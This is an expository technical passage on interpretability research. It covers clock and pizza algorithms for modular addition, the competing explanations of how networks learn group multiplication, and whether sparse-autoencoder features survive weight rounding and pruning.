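A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With *k* = 1, the inputs are at five sevenths and four sevenths of a turn. They add up to nine sevenths, which points in the same direction as two sevenths.

| Candidate *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Sum |
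|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives 2 the highest score, but using both increases its lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113 with *k* = 1, the two numbers next to the right answer score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

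A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Replacing the real logits with this sum reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the variation it left out was mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

The network could have used frequencies other than those five. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for any odd prime modulus, a wide enough ReLU network can add correctly with any nonzero frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the ones that appear to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. The waves don't have to be cosines either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes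 three idealised networks, built from cosine waves, square waves or a mixture, and proves that all three approach perfect accuracy as they get wider. So "this network adds angles" could be true of a great many sets of weights, whereas "this network uses frequency 35" is a claim about one.

### The clock and the pizza

The second step of the algorithm multiplies numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. Attention makes this easy, because a head multiplies whatever it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. The network with ordinary attention used Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues named the clock, while the one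 with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which they named the pizza.

A pizza network starts from the same points on a circle but averages them. The midpoint of the points for *a* and *b* is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is, or which slice of the pizza the midpoint falls in. ReLU neurons can do this without multiplying, because they can compute absolute values and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The two algorithms give these scores:

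clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every candidate *c*, so it doesn't change which one scores highest, but it makes some sums much less certain than others. Modulo 7 with *k* = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all equal 2. A clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, but a pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90 and 0.22. On a 12-hour face, a pizza can fail completely, because numbers opposite each other have their midpoint at the centre. This is true of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10.

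Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to tell the algorithms apart. Their "distance irrelevance" is the variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its variation among all pairs. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, whose logit depends mainly on *a* − *b*. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in the vectors for *a* and *b*. The pizza algorithm's logits respond to both in the same way because it uses only the average of the two vectors.

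| Measure | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the responses to *a* and *b* | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

In the most convincing test, the team removed everything from the input vectors except one circle. The pizza network's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as its formula predicts, and averaged 32.8 per cent. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. The intact pizza network reaches 100 per cent because it uses several circles, and pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

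How well a formula fits a network's logits is weaker evidence of which algorithm the network uses. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in scores generated by the other, so the clock formula's 75 per cent does not show that the network partly uses the clock. The same paper examined networks that had learned to add modulo 31 under several learning rules, which are different ways of calculating weight adjustments. All had clock-like outputs, with a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, so in these networks the algorithm stayed the same when the training method changed.

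Zhong and colleagues found that the algorithm a network learned depended on its mix of ordinary and fixed attention. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with a lot learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they learned the clock algorithm, and some networks may have combined the two. These two algorithms do not cover every network. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had input vectors that lay on clear circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

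### From addition to shuffling cards

A network that adds modulo 113 combines rotations, which form a group. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group called *S*₅. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked in *A Toy Model of Universality* whether the clock algorithm was a special case of an algorithm for all finite groups.

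Their algorithm uses representations. A representation *ρ* assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one operation after the other. Every finite group has a limited list of basic ("irreducible") representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. The network gives each candidate *c* the score

tr(*ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If *c* is the right answer, it exactly undoes the combination of *a* and *b*. The product is then the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For modular addition, each frequency gives a basic representation by rotations, and the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), twice the clock's score.

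Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starts each, and reported that every network fitted this algorithm. They also trained 50 MLPs on *S*₅ that differed only in their random start. Most learned two representations, typically the one-dimensional "sign", which records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Others learned more, or different ones. The networks usually learned the sign first, but they learned the rest in no fixed order.

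The team therefore distinguished two forms of universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar things. Strong universality means they all learn the same features and circuits and, in the strictest version, learn them in the same order. Weak universality means each network learns its own subset of a common family of features and circuits. The results support the weak form and count against the strong one. If only the weak form holds, a claim about the algorithm can be true of a network trained from a new random initialization even when a claim about particular directions is not.

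### A dispute over the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. Instead, almost every neuron's input from each of the two shuffles was constant on the cosets of some subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the main one, such as the 24 shuffles of five cards that leave the first card in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into equal parts, such as the shuffles that move that card to place 2, those that move it to place 3, and so on.

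After two shuffles, the card that began in place 1 is in place 5 only if the first shuffle moved it to some place *j* and the second moved the card at *j* to place 5. One neuron can check this with a list of five numbers, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, one for each place. The first shuffle determines where the card goes, and the second determines which place supplies the card for place 5. The neuron subtracts the number for where the card goes from the number for the place that supplies place 5. There are three possible results:

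- Zero means that the places match, so the card ends in place 5. The neuron stays silent.
- A positive number means that they don't match. The neuron fires and lowers the score of every answer that puts this card in place 5.
- A negative number also means that they don't match, but ReLU turns it into zero, so other neurons have to rule out the wrong answers.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks trained on *S*₅. In 126 of the networks, removing the neurons that did not fit the account left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of the input from one shuffle reduced accuracy to zero, because the numbers no longer cancelled, but reversing both signs did no harm. The researchers also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that neurons fired for negative differences too. The loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹², even though the networks had been trained with ReLU.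 The coset account predicts this improvement, but the account based on matrix multiplication does not.

The networks' outputs could not have settled the dispute, because a network that multiplied matrices and one that counted correctly placed cards could give every answer exactly the same score. For the standard representation, the trace in Chughtai and colleagues' formula equals the number of cards that *c* puts in the right place, minus one.

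Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. The values a neuron receives from each shuffle are both constant on cosets and drawn from a single basic representation. Neither account explained how the neurons work together. For the standard representation, there is a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of starting and final places, and in the networks that Wu and colleagues understood, all 25 neurons used the same list of five numbers.

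The method works because the neurons share one list of numbers. Each candidate answer has five neurons that can lower its score, one for each card, and each neuron depends on the difference between two numbers on the list. For the right answer, all five differences are zero. For a wrong answer, some are nonzero, but the five still add up to zero because each number on the list is added once and subtracted once. At least one difference must therefore be positive, and its neuron lowers the wrong answer's score. If every neuron had its own list, as the coset account allows, a wrong answer might have no positive difference.

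The fuller account also explains why networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation of *S*₅ much more often than the other four-dimensional one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other. Under weak universality, researchers can thus sometimes predict which representations networks will learn more often, if they measure simplicity in the right way.

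Wu and colleagues then turned each explanation into a proof about a network's accuracy. They used the explanation to build an idealised network, calculated the margin by which its right answers outscore the wrong ones, and worked out a limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Where the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. If the idealised network follows the shared-list pattern exactly, its margin is the same for every pair of shuffles, so one calculation covers all 14,400 pairs.

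Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks that had the same architecture and task but different random starts. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of those departed from the pattern, for example by using different lists for different neurons, but still gave the right answers. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. This is only weak evidence against it, because the researchers had to choose how to turn an informal account into a proof and may have been too pessimistic.

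They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method as described, and the results went in the same direction. An explanation can therefore pass several well-designed causal tests and still be wrong about how the network's parts work together.

### One algorithm for both clock and pizza?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and MLPs all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset (the first gives 3, 10, 17, 24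 and so on), and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

Neurons do something similar, but less exactly. In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 can respond equally to 0, 6, 12 and the other multiples of 6, which form a coset. Modulo 67, which is not a multiple of 6, the same neuron responds most to 0, slightly less to 6 and 61, less again to 12 and 55, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, a network has neurons at a few random frequencies. The neurons at each frequency favour approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network adds the results so that the answer stands out.

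This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus *n*. With one reasonable choice of margin and probability of success, the formula gives about ln *n* frequencies. That is 4.7 for a modulus of 113, and Nanda and colleagues found five. McCracken and colleagues observed logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and MLPs with moduli into the thousands. They also replaced every neuron in MLPs of up to four layers with the simple wave that fitted it best, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings.

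There were exceptions. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learn all of the roughly *n*/2 possible frequencies, and the team does not know why. In transformers, simple waves were enough only for the first layer. Later layers needed an extra term in *a* + *b*, which makes the formula more flexible, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

Clocks and pizzas both fit the approximate-coset description partly because it is less specific. An approximate coset can have almost any length, and every wave is positive on some run of evenly spaced numbers. Once researchers know that a neuron computes a wave, they learn nothing more by finding that it is active on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every such wave satisfies their theorem.

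The abstract algorithm also fails to predict the result of the intervention that distinguished clocks from pizzas, which was to remove all but one circle. The algorithm doesn't mention *a* − *b*, and the formula that McCracken and colleagues use for a network's total score is a sum of clock scores. Someone who relied on it would expect the intervention to affect every difference *a* − *b* alike. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, it ruined performance for some differences but not for others.

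What the abstraction leaves out here is how the waves line up. A neuron of this kind computes

ReLU(cos(*wa* + *φ*₁) + cos(*wb* + *φ*₂))

where the phases *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ shift the two waves. With fixed attention, the neuron receives only the sum of the two input vectors, so its phases have to be equal. The expression inside the brackets then becomes 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*), which contains the pizza's extra factor. If the two phases vary independently from neuron to neuron, as in the construction that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* analyses, the dependence on *a* − *b* averages out. Both networks fit the abstract algorithm, but they fail on different inputs when someone removes a circle.

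The abstraction seems true and informative, but coarser than the competing descriptions. It rules out a network that has only memorised its training data, and it predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs. It does not predict changes that depend on how neurons with the same frequency work together. An engineer who wanted to compress the input vectors would still need to know whether the network used the clock or the pizza algorithm. McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at Marr's computational level, above the steps by which a network gets its answer.

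*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) suggests that these networks all approximate the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum, but through different intermediate representations. Clock and pizza would then be two ways of implementing the same map, and would count as different algorithms only if the description includes the intermediate steps.

### What these networks can show about language models

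Results from small networks can disprove general claims. The 50 networks trained on *S*₅ show that the same data and architecture do not guarantee the same features, so researchers can't assume they do in a larger model. Small networks also let researchers test their methods on problems where they can check the answer. But two careful teams still disagreed about cosets in a network with one hidden layer, even though they could test every possible input. Stander and colleagues expect language models to be harder, since researchers have neither a complete set of inputs nor a mathematical theory of the task.

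The lack of a theory also makes weak universality hard to test on text. Mathematicians had already listed every basic representation of each group, so Chughtai and colleagues could show that each network's representations came from a common family. They hope for a similar "periodic table" of features for real tasks, but nobody has such a list for English. Without one, researchers who find different features in two language models can't easily tell whether both sets belong to one family.

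What a network appears to be doing can depend on the mathematics used to analyse it. Researchers studying modular multiplication had found that transformers used all frequencies, with no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock analysis to this task through discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³ (since 27 leaves remainder 6), so 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which is 5. A clock that works on the exponents is hard to recognise when the numbers are kept in their usual order.

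Results from toy networks don't establish how often language models vary in the same way. Researchers train toy networks on a single task, usually with a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions. A language model learns many tasks at once and can reuse what it learned for one task on another. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out what month comes six months after August. The model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, whereas a small network trained only on months would probably add them on circles, modulo 12.

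## What happens to features when weights are rounded or removed

Nobody has a list of the features a language model could learn, so researchers have to extract its features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is itself a trained network, before they can test whether those features survive rounding or pruning. If the features they find before and after compression differ, the model may have changed, or the two SAEs may just have learned different features.

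### Two dictionaries from one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how much SAEs differ when the model stays the same. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another and counted the pair as a match if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of features had a match. In SAEs with 32,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent did. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

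Some of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in a second SAE responded to something unrelated.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most reappeared in nearly all of them or hardly any. Features that rarely reappeared were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Some of the differences between seeds therefore come from dividing up the same region in different ways, rather than from differences over whether the model uses it.

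*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found far less agreement. Between SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model, only 1 to 4 per cent of features were each other's nearest match with a similarity of at least 0.7. The most likely reason is that these SAEs were trained on only 1.5 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, who found that overlap increases with training time.

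### Frozen, retrained and pruned dictionaries

Researchers have compared compressed models with their originals in three ways. They have applied the original model's SAE unchanged to both models, trained a new SAE on the compressed model, or deleted weights from the original SAE as well as from the model.

| Dictionary | What it tests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Whether the old features still respond to the same text | A feature may have moved to a direction that the old SAE doesn't read |
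| Retrained | Whether a fresh analysis would find the same features | SAEs can differ, or agree, because of their random starts |
| Pruned | Whether a cheap edit to the old SAE can replace retraining | An SAE can reconstruct activations well without keeping each feature's meaning |

An auditor who sets an alarm using the research copy of a model and runs it on the deployed copy is relying on a frozen dictionary, meaning a set of features that isn't refitted to the deployed copy. Rounding and pruning keep the network's coordinates, so the auditor can compare features between the two copies without matching them first, unless engineers also rotated the model.

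### Rounding with the dictionary frozen

Duan used a frozen dictionary in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* to follow features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B as the number of bits per weight fell from 8 to 4. The method was round-to-nearest, the simplest form of quantization. The weights *w* that produce one output number share a scale *s*, and with *b* bits each weight becomes

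*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w*/*s*), where *s* = max|*w*| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1).

Suppose four weights are 0.70, 0.26, −0.12 and 0.04. With 4 bits, the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10, and the weights round to 0.70, 0.30, −0.10 and 0. With 8 bits, the scale is 0.70/127, or about 0.0055, and they round to 0.700, 0.259, −0.121 and 0.039. If the largest weight were 7.0 instead, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0, and the other three weights would round to zero.

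Duan ran the original and rounded models on the same text and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. The percentages cover only features that were active on more than 0.1 per cent of tokens in the original model, which excludes more than half of each dictionary.

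| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

When Gemma's weights were rounded to 7 bits, its perplexity improved even though 18.7 per cent of its active features had degraded. An engineer comparing the two versions by perplexity alone would have preferred the rounded model to the original.

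The improvement may be an artefact of the test. Gemma's perplexity before rounding was an extremely poor 459, partly because the test restarted the model's context every 256 tokens. When Duan repeated the test with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, the starting perplexity fell to 46. Perplexity still improved at 7 bits and now also improved at 6 bits, where barely half of the features survived. But 46 is also poor for a model of this size, so something in the set-up may have worsened Gemma's score, and rounding may have happened to offset it. Pythia is a less dramatic but more convincing example. Its perplexity rose by only 2.3 per cent at 7 bits, which many engineers would accept, while 13.7 per cent of its features degraded.

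How many features survive also depends on the layer and the survival threshold. The finding that half of Pythia's features degrade at 6 bits is for layer 4 with a threshold of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, 80.1 per cent of that layer's features survived, and with 0.95 only 44.4 per cent did. In layer 2 of the same rounded model, 99.95 per cent survived with the 0.9 threshold, perhaps because rounding errors had passed through fewer layers.

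Rounding harmed weak features most. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a feature's activations have variance *V* across tokens and that rounding adds unrelated noise with variance *N*. The correlation between old and new activations is then

*c* = 1 / √(1 + *N*/*V*).

The correlation drops below 0.9 when the noise exceeds about 23 per cent of the feature's variance, and below 0.5 when it exceeds three times that variance. The same noise can therefore distort a weak feature but leave a strong one almost unchanged. When Duan divided features into quarters by their highest activation, 13 per cent of features in the lowest quarter and 96 per cent in the highest survived at 6 bits in Pythia, compared with 5 and 92 per cent in Gemma.

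If noise is the main problem, its source should matter little. Duan also pruned each model by deleting the smallest 16 to 18 per cent of its weights, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding. The overlap, meaning the number of features that failed under both changes divided by the number that failed under either, was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. Random sets of the same sizes would have given about 0.24 and 0.37. More of Gemma's features failed under pruning than under rounding, so 0.79 is as high as its overlap could have been, and practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

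### Pruning with a retrained dictionary

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a newer method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it acts on and deletes the weights with the smallest products. Suppose a weight of 0.1 acts on inputs of about 50, and a weight of 0.4 acts on inputs of about 5. Their products are 5 and 2, so Wanda would delete the 0.4 first, while magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 first.

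Borobia and colleagues applied both methods to Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained new SAEs on each pruned model and counted the original features that had a mutual nearest match with a similarity of at least 0.7. The unpruned Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 64.

| Weights removed from Gemma 3 | Magnitude: matched | Magnitude: perplexity | Wanda: matched | Wanda: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
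| 20% | 73% | 94 | 84% | 286 |
| 30% | 52% | 333 | 67% | 822 |
| 60% | 1% | over 1 million | 17% | 110,751 |

Wanda also kept more features in the other models. With 30 per cent of the weights removed from Gemma 2, 79 per cent of features had a match under Wanda and 21 per cent under magnitude pruning. With half removed from Llama, the figures were 71 and 51 per cent. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda gave better perplexity too, but in their own figures for Gemma 3, magnitude pruning did better with 20 to 40 per cent of the weights removed, so anyone choosing by perplexity in that range would have picked the method that kept fewer features.

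The match rates look too high. Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model share 1 to 4 per cent of their features, yet an SAE trained on a pruned model shares up to 84 per cent with one trained on the original. Pruning should not make SAEs agree more. The most likely explanation is that the SAEs for the pruned and original models started from the same random weights, since Borobia and colleagues use seed 0 as their reference when they compare models.

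Two SAEs can have matching features because they started from the same random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a tenth of the way through training, an SAE's reconstructions were nearly as good as they would get, but its feature directions were still close to where they started, with typical similarities of around 0.8. Suppose a feature starts as the same vector in two SAEs and drifts independently in each until its similarity to the start is 0.84. The two versions then have a similarity of about 0.84², or 0.7, which is enough to count as a match even if the SAEs trained on unrelated activations. Paulo and Belrose raised the same concern about an earlier study of neighbouring layers in Gemma 2. The study used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public Google DeepMind collection in which every SAE started from the same seed.

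Borobia and colleagues argue that their results can't come from variation between SAEs, because matches between original and pruned models are 18 to 29 times as common as matches between seeds. But the SAEs for the original and pruned models share a seed, so the comparison isn't fair. A better control would be to train a second SAE from seed 0 on a different sample of the original model's activations, which would show how often features match when only the sample changes.

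The results are still informative. Matches in Gemma 3 fell to 1 per cent under heavy magnitude pruning, so a shared starting point doesn't guarantee a match. The bias should also affect both pruning methods to a similar degree, which makes Wanda's advantage more believable than the exact percentages.

### Which features survive

Surprisingly, rare features survived best in Borobia and colleagues' study. When 30 per cent of Gemma 3's weights were removed, smallest first, 76.0 per cent of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6 per cent of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. The researchers suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, so deleting weights almost anywhere harms them.

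The SAEs' shared initialization could explain much of this pattern. Training mostly adjusts a feature on tokens where it is active, so a rare feature probably stays closer to its initial direction and matches its counterpart in the other SAE regardless of how pruning changed the model. Comparisons between SAEs trained from different seeds are consistent with this explanation, because rare features match least well in them. Paulo and Belrose found that the features with the lowest activity had no counterpart in any other SAE, although some frequent features also lacked one.

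The frozen dictionary avoids this problem because there is no second SAE, and its results partly support Borobia and colleagues. Duan found that frequent features were more vulnerable to both rounding and pruning, and that rarer ones did better once the analysis controlled for activation strength. Rare features therefore probably have an advantage, though perhaps a much smaller one than the retrained dictionaries suggest.

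The two studies also tried to predict which features would survive. Such predictions can be scored by the probability that a randomly chosen survivor ranks above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Borobia and colleagues reached 0.80 using firing rate (how often a feature is active) and the share of weights removed. Duan reached 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma using firing rate and three measures of activation strength. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the studies define survival differently, and excluding features with firing rates below 0.1 per cent changes what counts as "rare". But activation strength seems to predict survival better than firing rate does, so an auditor worried about a rare safety feature should check how strongly it activates before assuming that its rarity protects it.

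Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive have a larger effect on the model's output. They removed the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, one at a time, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The two groups had almost identical effects, 0.695 and 0.696 in the original Gemma 3. The researchers conclude that a feature's survival does not predict its causal importance.

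However, this test was very unlikely to find a difference. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the result with the original model. Their SAEs missed 36 to 41 per cent of the variation in the unpruned models' activations. That error is present whichever feature is removed, and is probably much larger than the effect of removing one feature among thousands. Comparing the reconstructions with and without the feature would have isolated its effect. Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed many features at once, found that features stable across seeds mattered much more than unstable ones, but they did not compress the model.

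### How the old dictionary can still work

Other results seem to contradict the finding that half the features can degrade. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They compared the original SAEs with retrained ones and with copies of the originals with some weights removed. The table gives the share of variation in the half-pruned Gemma's layer 12 activations that each SAE reproduced.

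| Activations | Original SAE | Original with 25% of its weights removed | Original with 50% removed | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.727 | 0.859 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.539 | 0.750 |
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |

On the residual stream, the original SAE did almost as well as the retrained one. Its reconstructions even preserved the model's predictions slightly better when substituted for the real activations. The gap between the two SAEs was wider on MLP outputs. Gupte and colleagues concluded that engineers may not need to retrain an SAE for each compressed model, and that a lightly pruned copy of the original works about as well.

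The retrained SAEs may have been a weak baseline. One test measures whether editing features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. For MLP outputs, the original SAE scored 0.55 and the retrained one scored 0.19. An SAE trained on the pruned model's own activations should not do so much worse, so its training probably went badly.

These results would be compatible with Duan's even if retraining were perfect. A reconstruction score compares an SAE's output with the compressed model's activations, whether or not those resemble the original model's, while Duan's correlation compares each feature with the same feature before compression. Reconstruction scores also add up variation over all features, so a few strong ones can dominate the total, whereas a survival count counts every feature equally.

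Suppose a model has ten independent features, two with a variance of 40 and eight with a variance of 2.5, for a total of 100. Pruning adds noise with a variance of 1 to each. By the formula above, the two strong features have correlations of 0.99 and survive, while the eight weak ones have correlations of 0.85 and count as degraded. But the total noise variance is only 10, against an original total of 100, so an SAE could still reproduce most of the variation in the new activations.

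In an extreme case, Borobia and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of Gemma 3's weights, then applied a public SAE trained on the original model. The SAE left only 2.4 per cent of the variation in activations unexplained, compared with 1.1 per cent in the original, even though the pruned model could barely predict text (its perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020). But only 31 per cent of features had matches in a retrained SAE. In Gemma 2, the same pruning raised the unexplained share from 26.7 to 37.3 per cent, so even good reconstruction is not guaranteed.

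Tests of what features can do are more demanding. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, applied frozen SAEs to four models after removing half of the models' weights. The figures below are averages for layers 9 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. For the last two rows, the researchers deleted ten features at a time and checked whether this removed a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, and whether it affected one concept without harming others.

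| Test (higher is better) | Unpruned | Wanda | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.876 | 0.851 | 0.778 |
| Predictions kept when the reconstruction replaces the activations | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.305 | 0.240 | 0.130 |
| Affecting only the intended concept | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

After Wanda pruning, the old SAE preserved the model's predictions as well as before, but its features were 21 and 28 per cent less effective in the deletion tests. After magnitude pruning, they were 57 and 79 per cent less effective. The prediction scores hardly show this loss, but an engineer using these features to edit the model would notice it.

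Gupte and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for Wanda's advantage. If pruning changes a weight matrix by Δ*W*, the output for an input *x* changes by Δ*Wx*. Let *ε*² be the average squared length of that change, and let *L* limit how fast the SAE's output can vary with its input. They prove that

√(error after pruning) ≤ √(error before) + (1 + *L*)*ε*,

where "error" is the SAE's average squared reconstruction error. Magnitude pruning minimises the size of Δ*W* without regard to the inputs, while Wanda approximately minimises *ε*² itself.

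The theorem only partly explains these results. It concerns overall reconstruction, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular feature survives. Middle layers degraded most in the experiments even though *ε*² was lowest there, which the researchers attribute to errors from earlier layers. The proof also needs a finite *L*, which the SAEs for Gemma don't have because each feature jumps from zero to a positive value at a threshold. An arbitrarily small change near the threshold can turn a feature on or off.

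Good test scores are also weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B whose feature directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. If nearly random directions can do this well, an old SAE's success on a compressed model does not show that the model still uses the features as their labels suggest.

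### Better quantizers than simple rounding

Companies usually round the weights of deployed models with more careful methods than the one Duan simulated. GPTQ, for example, rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the errors so far. AWQ scales up the weights that act on large inputs before rounding them, so that they lose less precision. Both are designed to limit changes in a layer's output, much as Wanda is in pruning. They should therefore preserve more features than simple rounding with the same number of bits, but nobody seems to have published a test of SAE features under either method.

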